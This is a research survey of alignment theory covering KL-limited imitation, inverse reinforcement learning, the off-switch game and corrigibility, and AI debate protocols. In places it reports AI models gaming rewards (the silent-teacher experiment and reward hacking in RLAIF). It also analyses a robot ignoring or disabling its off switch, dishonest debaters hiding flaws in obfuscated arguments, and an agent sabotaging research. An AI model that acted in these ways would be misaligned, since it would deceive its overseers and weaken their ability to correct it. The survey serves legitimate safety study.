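If $\Delta$ were 20, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, and a limit of 14 nats would allow the agent to make the switch with certainty. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that used the same imitator to choose a whole plan would make the switch at most one time in ten thousand. A real program would probably need far more than 20 extra bits, so a tight enough limit could still work. But a limit of 0.1 nats per action adds up to 1,000 nats over 10,000 actions, which is why Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total.

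More training data helps very little. It can only help by including simple events that had not happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still has not happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because new road conditions keep appearing even after enormous amounts of driving.

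An experiment tested whether anything like this happens in practice. An agent was trained to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the default and the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a limit of 20 nats for a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of the 20 nats on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself was likely to produce more of them.

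With a limit of 10 nats, the agent fell silent less consistently. That limit lets the agent always do something that Mixtral does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent had probably moved much further from real teachers than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5-turbo rated Mixtral's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

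The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. But the experiment shows that an agent can use a small allowance to push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow.

Replacing KL divergence with another common measure, total variation distance, would make things worse. Under that limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the default is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

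Cohen and colleagues instead propose replacing the default with Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which asks for help when its plausible models disagree. As long as the true model is among them, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the person. It also never does anything the person would never do. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far the agent surpasses people.

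## Learning from and deferring to humans who make mistakes

An AI system that imitates a trusted person also copies that person's mistakes. To do better, it has to work out what the person was trying to achieve. But people are bounded agents too, so their actions are an unreliable guide to what they want.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a high reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, searching for a reward function that would explain a given policy, which is usually a record of what someone did. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), this requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to their actions.

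The simplest behavioural model assumes perfect rationality, so it treats even a chess beginner's blunders as deliberate. Under this model, someone who chooses tea nine times and coffee once must value the two equally, because otherwise they would always have chosen the one they preferred.

Researchers therefore usually assume that people are Boltzmann-rational:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

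Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ if they act perfectly from then on, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect rationality. With $\beta = 1$, they choose the better of two options 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if it is better by 3. IRL uses the formula in reverse to infer what people value from what they choose. If someone with $\beta = 1$ chooses tea over coffee nine times out of ten, the best estimate is that they value tea about 2.2 more, because $e^{2.2}$ is about 9.

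Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random and assumes that costly ones are rarer. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose a chess beginner falls for the same trick in nine games out of ten and loses the queen each time. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the beginner would rather lose the queen than keep it, and observing more games makes it more certain.

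Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared how different biases in simulated people affected a system's inferences about their rewards. Assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged these inferences far more than the biases did when the system knew about them. In one case, a person who looked at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. The Boltzmann model implied that the nearby reward could not be much worse. Irrationality can also help the system if it knows the kind of irrationality involved. A perfect chooser takes the better of two options whether it is better by 1 or by 100, but a noisy chooser makes mistakes more often when the difference is small, so the frequency of mistakes indicates its size.

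Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, put particular biases into the model. Their simulated people can have false beliefs and can discount hyperbolically, so a reward loses much of its value over a short delay but little more over a longer one. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward $t$ minutes away by $1 + t$. They set out for a restaurant five minutes away and pass a doughnut shop after three minutes. Dinner is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 6. At the start, the discounted value of dinner is 10/6, or about 1.7, and that of the doughnut is 6/4, or 1.5, so they prefer dinner. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and dinner 10/3, or about 3.3, so they stop and eat the doughnut.

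If a person goes to a doughnut shop instead of a restaurant, a Boltzmann model would probably conclude that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' algorithm also considers whether they gave in to temptation or wrongly believed that the restaurant was closed. If they take a longer route the next day to avoid the shop, temptation becomes the better explanation. The algorithm made the same kinds of inference as human judges, although observing only a few actions often left several explanations possible.

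### Separating goals from irrationality

Evans and colleagues had to choose which biases to include. A more general system would learn a person's goals and biases together, without being told what kinds of bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot provide enough information to do this.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The table gives five explanations of the chess beginner's moves.

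| The beginner's goal | The beginner's planner |
|---|---|
| To win | Pursues the goal but overlooks some threats |
| To make exactly the moves the beginner makes | Pursues the goal perfectly |
| None | Makes these moves whatever the goal is |
| To avoid making these moves | Always does the worst thing for the goal |
| To lose | Pursues the opposite of the goal but overlooks some threats |

All five predict the same move in every possible position, so watching more games cannot separate them.

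Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, does not settle what the beginner wants. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the beginner's moves, so none can be much simpler than the moves. The planners that are perfect, indifferent or always wrong add only a few lines of code to a description of the moves, so those explanations are among the simplest possible. The explanation that the beginner wants to lose is about as simple as the one that the beginner wants to win, because it only reverses the goal and the planner.

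The true explanation is probably more complex, because it also has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally but do not prove it. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of these people's goals would have to separate this effect from each price, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

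People do judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and that an AI system would need such assumptions too. One candidate is that people are resource-rational, meaning that they use limited computation efficiently. On this assumption, the beginner overlooks threats because checking every reply would take too long. Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult to turn this idea into a usable model of people. They also object that explaining biases as good shortcuts for our ancestors' environment assumes that people aim for roughly what evolution optimizes for.

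Kosoy disagrees with their conclusion. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she accepts that every policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, but argues that behaviour can still reveal goals. One way to infer goals from behaviour is to credit people with a goal only if it is much simpler than any program that achieves it as well as they do. Winning at chess could pass this test, because the goal is short and a program that plays as well as the beginner is longer. The goal of making exactly the beginner's moves fails, because it takes as long to describe as the moves. Losing also fails, because very simple programs lose more often than the beginner.

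This test has to exclude programs that are too slow to run, because Shannon's exhaustive search is a short program that plays perfect chess. It also assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, so someone who has tried and failed ten times to quit smoking would hardly count as wanting to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an assumption of this kind is necessary.

### When the model of the human is slightly wrong

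In practice, a developer would choose a behavioural model that is roughly right and hope that the inferred goals are roughly right too. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that the inferred goals can still be badly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs have a distance of about 0.5.

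Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can provably lead to a distance of about 0.5 between the true and inferred reward functions. For example, suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a shop first, which they value at 1. Their discount factor is 0.9 per step, but the system assumes 0.91. The system could infer a reward of −181 for going to the shop and 200 for going home from there, because −181 + 0.91 × 200 = 1. At the person's real discount factor, these rewards total −181 + 0.9 × 200 = −1, so a person with these rewards would go straight home.

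Errors about how actions affect the world can have the same effect. Suppose a person dislikes stepping straight to the right (a reward of −1) but enjoys sliding diagonally to the right (a reward of +2). On a slippery floor where two in three steps to the right become diagonal slides, stepping right gives them an average reward of 1. A system that models the floor as dry would infer that they like moving straight to the right.

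People with very different goals can also behave almost identically. Someone with a very faint preference for tea behaves almost exactly like someone with a very faint preference for coffee. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem remains even if all reward functions must be the same size, because large rewards can nearly cancel out, as they do in the shop example. A mistake about $\beta$, however, is harmless. If the true value is 2 and the system assumes 1, it infers rewards that are twice as large but still rank every policy correctly.

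These are worst cases, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also construct a small bias that causes a very large error, but the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the system happens to observe. Under a further condition, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

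Here $\theta^*$ is the list of numbers that defines the true reward function, and $\tilde{\theta}$ is the system's estimate of it. The right-hand side contains the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the model $\tilde{\pi}$, so halving this divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error. The constant $c$ is larger if behaviour depends more sharply on the rewards.

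Roughly, the condition is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. But in their experiments, which included simulated biases and data from real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the rewards.

Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to interpret and that the proof assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some new environments greatly amplify a small error in the rewards. The bound therefore gives less protection when a system uses the inferred goals in situations very different from those where it observed people.

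### The off-switch game

If a system cannot be sure what people want, it can let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when it would have a reason to do so. A robot is considering an action but does not know how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, which is 0 if the robot is switched off.

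A rational human allows the robot's action if it is worth more than 0 and switches the robot off if the action is worth less than 0, so a robot that waits for the human's decision can take good actions and avoid bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

For example, suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human stops the action whenever it is bad.

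Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. The human then allows a good action with probability $1 - e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 10\,e \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a rational human | Error rate below which waiting pays |
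|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The robot waits for the human only if it expects the human to be wrong less often than it would be if it acted on its own. As the robot becomes more confident, fewer people meet this standard.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational, so serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. With $\beta = 0.2$, the human misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth +1 or −1 about 45 per cent. In the example, the robot would wait for this human at a confidence of 0.6 but not at 0.9.

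If the robot's beliefs about the action's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] \;-\; |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value increases, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on the action's value, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

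A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the 0.9 in the table is the robot's own estimate, and a robot that has inferred the wrong goals from a faulty model of people may be just as confident. It would then ignore the off switch when people most need it.

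*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a game in which a human communicates a preference and a robot uses a machine learning model to estimate the human's utilities from it. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about those utilities, so a model that gives estimates without any measure of uncertainty is dangerous.

Designers could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

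### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right, so it does not depend on the robot's opinion of the human. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in a fixed order of priority:

1. Propose an action and wait for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
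3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that remove future options.
5. Do the task.

He chose a short list partly because of his earlier results on how much communication it takes to agree on many objectives. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on the five, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. One of the conditions on the weights is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\,\alpha_5$$

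where the task score lies between $-B$ and $B$. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, which costs $2\alpha_1$. The most it could gain elsewhere is $2\alpha_3$ for telling the truth instead of lying, $\alpha_4$ for having less impact and $2B\alpha_5$ for doing better at the task. Half of this total is the right-hand side, so the agent always loses by acting without approval.

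Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, an agent following any optimal policy waits for the human, keeps the switch working and tells the truth, however often the human errs. In the example with confidence 0.6, the agent would wait even for a human who is wrong 70 per cent of the time, although waiting is then worth 6 − 7 = −1 and acting is worth 2. Nayebi acknowledges that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial. To prove that people also benefit, he has to limit human error by assuming that the human switches the agent off whenever the human's own information favours doing so.

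A second theorem covers many rounds and agents that learn their objectives and plan imperfectly. The agent might gain later from disobeying now, so the weights must make the loss from disobeying larger than any later gain. Nayebi's conditions allow this only if the discount factor is below 1/9, because the possible later gains depend on the sum of all the weights, which is more than four times $\alpha_4$. The agent must therefore value a reward three steps ahead at less than 1/700 of an immediate one.

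The limit on the probability of failure is proportional to the agent's errors, but it also contains a factor that grows more than ninefold with each round and exceeds 400 million over ten rounds. The growth comes from discounting, as it does with Tětek and colleagues' agents that can rewrite themselves. The theorem's guarantee that people benefit is weaker still, because as stated it holds only for an agent that makes no errors and always achieves the highest possible task score. A designer might do better by having the agent check the four safety objectives one step at a time and plan ahead only for the task.

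Nayebi also considers hacked agents. No program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program would solve the halting problem. He argues that an efficient check is possible over a limited number of steps. But a check that had to catch every possible violation, however unlikely, would be at least as hard as 3-SAT, because an agent could choose truth values for a formula at random and disobey only if they satisfied it.

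### Agreements between people with limited time

Human limits cause errors, but people also have ways of reaching agreements despite them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems use these too. Contractualism is the view that people who want different things should do what they would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. This is seldom possible, so people use shortcuts. They imagine what the others would accept, ask what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, or apply a rule from earlier negotiations.

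Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI system should choose among such methods by weighing the quality of the agreement against the cost of reaching it:

$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i} \Delta u_i(x_m) \;-\; C(m, x_m)\Big]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement that method $m$ produces, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it compared with no agreement, and $C$ is the cost of the method. Multiplying the gains, as John Nash proposed, favours arrangements that avoid leaving anyone with very little. For example, an AI system might have to divide the use of a shared garden between two neighbours.

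| Method | Gains for the two neighbours | Product | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule "take turns" | 4 and 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Simulate a negotiation | 5 and 5 | 25 | 3 | 22 |
| Ask the neighbours to negotiate | 5 and 6 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Simulating a negotiation is best here. If all the gains were a fifth as large, the rule would be best, and if they were three times as large, it would be best for the neighbours to negotiate in person. In an experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a simple prompt could encourage a language model to trade effort against accuracy in this way when choosing its method.

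This approach also helps an AI system interpret what people do. If someone waits their turn when they could easily push in, IRL might infer that they enjoy waiting or have made a mistake. A system that models shared rules can better explain the waiting as following an agreement that saves everyone from negotiating each time.

The formula, which Levine and colleagues offer as only one possibility, depends on the units used to measure gains. Measuring one neighbour's gains in pence instead of pounds would make the product a hundred times larger without changing the cost, so the system would put in more effort for no good reason. Choosing a method also takes computation, so the regress that Russell and Subramanian wanted to avoid returns. To simulate a negotiation, the system needs to know what each neighbour wants, which it may have to infer from their imperfect behaviour.

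## Debate and agreement between parties with limited computation

People can correct an AI system only if they notice when it is wrong, and some answers are too complicated for anyone to check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that a second AI system look for the errors. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more information that was true and useful, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

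### Perfect play before a limited judge

Irving and colleagues analyse this game by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Without debaters, the judge can solve only problems in P. If one AI system can show the judge a solution, the judge can settle any problem in NP, because it only has to check the solution. A second system can raise objections. If the first system, Alice, recommends a holiday in Alaska, the judge may not know whether a better destination exists, but the second system, Bob, can win by naming one. Alice therefore does best to name the best destination at the start.

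Each further round lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class that limits a computer's memory but not its time. The proof uses a standard fact about this class. For every PSPACE problem, there is a polynomial-time judge $H$ such that the answer to a question $q$ is yes exactly when

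$$\exists x_1\, \forall y_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall y_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Alice can open with a statement $x_1$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another statement $x_2$, and so on until the judge accepts her case.

For example, suppose Alice says there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she gives the correct 97 for the lower half, she has to claim 76 for the upper half, which really has 75. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide that in two. She can choose which half to put her error in, but at least one half must be wrong. After ten rounds one number is left, perhaps 1,001, which Alice has to call prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 143. The judge has done some addition and checked one number instead of a thousand. For the primes below $2^{100}$,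 a hundred rounds would replace about $10^{30}$ checks.

Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also tested a very simple debate, in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which saw only six pixels in total. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

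A debate follows only one line of argument and relies on the debaters to choose the one that matters. In iterated amplification, a related proposal with no opponent, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new system to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with that system. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating and amplifying a baseline of human judgement. The person has to find a good way to split each question, whereas in a debate the debaters do this.

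### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know the correct count for each half. With limited computing power, he might know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a similar problem in debates between people. Dishonest debaters could often construct arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, including for all the physics questions in the study. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose an argument has a million steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and one is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, the chance of picking the wrong one is one in a million. The honest debater can only say there must be a flaw somewhere.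 But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of a million steps, and the judge has no easy way to tell the two cases apart.

A simple example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor it on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater cannot say which claim is false without knowing where the factors are. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn to distrust such arguments.

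They also describe a more general method. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer. After doing this twenty times, a debater defending a wrong answer has about ten false claims to build on, none of which looks unusual.

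Honest debaters can have trouble even when they are right. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90 per cent sure of an answer, but no reasonably short argument that a layperson could check. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge would have needed at least 99 per cent confidence in individual steps.

They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA. This class is like NP, except that the judge may toss coins and has a small chance of error. Without perfect play, then, debate falls from PSPACE to roughly what one AI system could achieve by showing the judge its solution. Barnes and Christiano suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned without an argument for each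 answer. (Christiano later turned to heuristic estimators.)

### Making the honest strategy cheap

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring that an honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more computation. The judge makes only a fixed number of judgements. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other, Bob, checks every step, and the judge rules only on one that Bob disputes, even if the argument has a million steps.

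This covers only problems that have an argument short enough to write out. If Alice had written a large program, she would have to document every part of it in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

When Bob's honest strategy takes this little computation, the judge may not need a second AI system. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows how to turn such a debate into a single-system argument with the same guarantees, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols of this type. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces how much human judgement a debate needs, but assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

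### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that examine only part of an argument, but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each claim is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
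2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
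4. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
5. At the lowest level, human judgement settles the last claim, and Alice gains or loses according to whether Bob was wrong in the direction she said.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which have to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his error there is at most 0.01. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's errors, so she gains very little by introducing a flaw that neither of them can find.

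Bob could give the same probabilities if all ten subclaims were true. Alice would know he was wrong about the main claim, but the largest error she could point to in any subclaim would again be 0.1. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

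| Ten true subclaims | All ten must be true | At least six must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed to overturn the conclusion | 1 | 5 |
| Bob's smallest possible error per subclaim if he is certain that the conclusion is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ρ | 10 | 2 |

A mathematical proof is like the argument in the middle column, and a conclusion that rests on many independent studies is like the one on the right. If Alice's arguments are stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly, she can beat any Bob. If Bob denies the truth, he must either make a large error that the judge will expose or contradict himself when he moves to more accurate probabilities. The amounts at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so what Alice gains when this happens exceeds anything she lost earlier.

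If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still cannot win on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe.

An honest Alice's expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. Against a suitable Bob, any Alice's average payoff is at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

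Bob can make η smaller by using more computation, but the amount he needs can be very large, even though the theory describes it as comparable to Alice's. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, an honest Alice can count on only about one four-millionth of a unit. To distinguish her from an Alice who is right 90 per cent of the time, η has to be less than a tenth of that. The limit on Bob's computation grows as $1/\eta^2$, which is then more than $10^{15}$. It also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q = 10$. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it.

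The safety claim also holds only on average over questions, so Alice could still lie successfully about rare ones. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving accepted that systematic human bias can undermine the method, and that Bob must know what Alice knows. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could use arguments that Bob could not defend against. The paper's first version also defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

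In the same discussion, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. The original problem was to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not solve it. She pointed out that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She would prefer a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters could have found a flaw if one existed. Irving agreed with her and hoped for more experiments.

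Later work suggests that this restriction is hard to avoid. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round, favouring those that matter most. If Alice is lying, he picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ in each round. For example, a claim may need six of its ten subclaims to be true, and Alice may say that all ten are. If she is lying, at least five are false, so Bob has at least an even chance of picking a false one. Over six levels, he catches her in at least one debate in 64 on average, while checking everything would take a million judgements. When all ten subclaims must be true, his chance over six levels can be as low as one in a million,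 so debate saves no work compared with checking everything.

This protocol works for every individual question, not only on average, and Bob's best strategy does not depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. On an argument with sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, such a protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions. Barnes's alternative would therefore have to use something besides these answers, perhaps the debaters' knowledge of where flaws are likely to be.

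### Whether training finds the honest strategy

Training may not find the honest strategy even if it is the best one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge make only a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. In many ordinary learning problems, a learner can get its error rate close to 1 per cent when 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. For debate, Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant $d$ above 1, there are cases where $k$ wrong verdicts cause at least on the order of $dk$ mistakes.

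Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate on questions about long reading passages. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and stronger language models judged the debates in place of a human. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to match the judge's labels, and the prover after every fifth batch to earn more reward.

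The models did not reach the honest equilibrium. The estimator's errors fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero, and its subclaims were often barely relevant to the claim they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

Guan and Hou attribute their results to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training by small adjustments can learn. The evidence for this is weak because the prover hardly changed during training, which looks more like a failure to learn anything than like learning to deceive. The models were small, the arguments had few levels, and the estimator learned from the judge's labels rather than from the game's payoffs. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results do not refute the theory.

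A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit errors in how the reward was measured, which is called reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. When the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 for a model trained on the true answers. With an even weaker judge, letting the first player reply to the critic helped prevent reward hacking.

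This worked only when Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which swayed the judge even when the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Their debates had only one or two replies and did not split claims into subclaims, so the results do not show what would happen with obfuscated arguments.

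*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. The agent must have learned to debate well, and debating well must imply being mostly honest. The agent must also stay honest after release, and its job must tolerate some errors. The theorems about debate mainly support the link between debating well and honesty, and the experiments test whether training produces good debaters.

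### How long agreement takes

Debaters are opponents, but another line of theory concerns how much parties must communicate when they want to agree. It starts from a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976, often summarised as "rational agents cannot agree to disagree". Suppose two ideal agents have a common prior, meaning they had the same beliefs before they received different evidence. If each knows the other's current probability for some event, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, their probabilities must be equal.

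For example, someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob want to know the probability that it is 3 or 4. Alice learns only whether the card is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows the other's groups. The card is 1.

| Message | What the listener learns |
|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | The card is not 7, 8 or 9 |
| Bob: 1/2 | The card is not 5 or 6 either |
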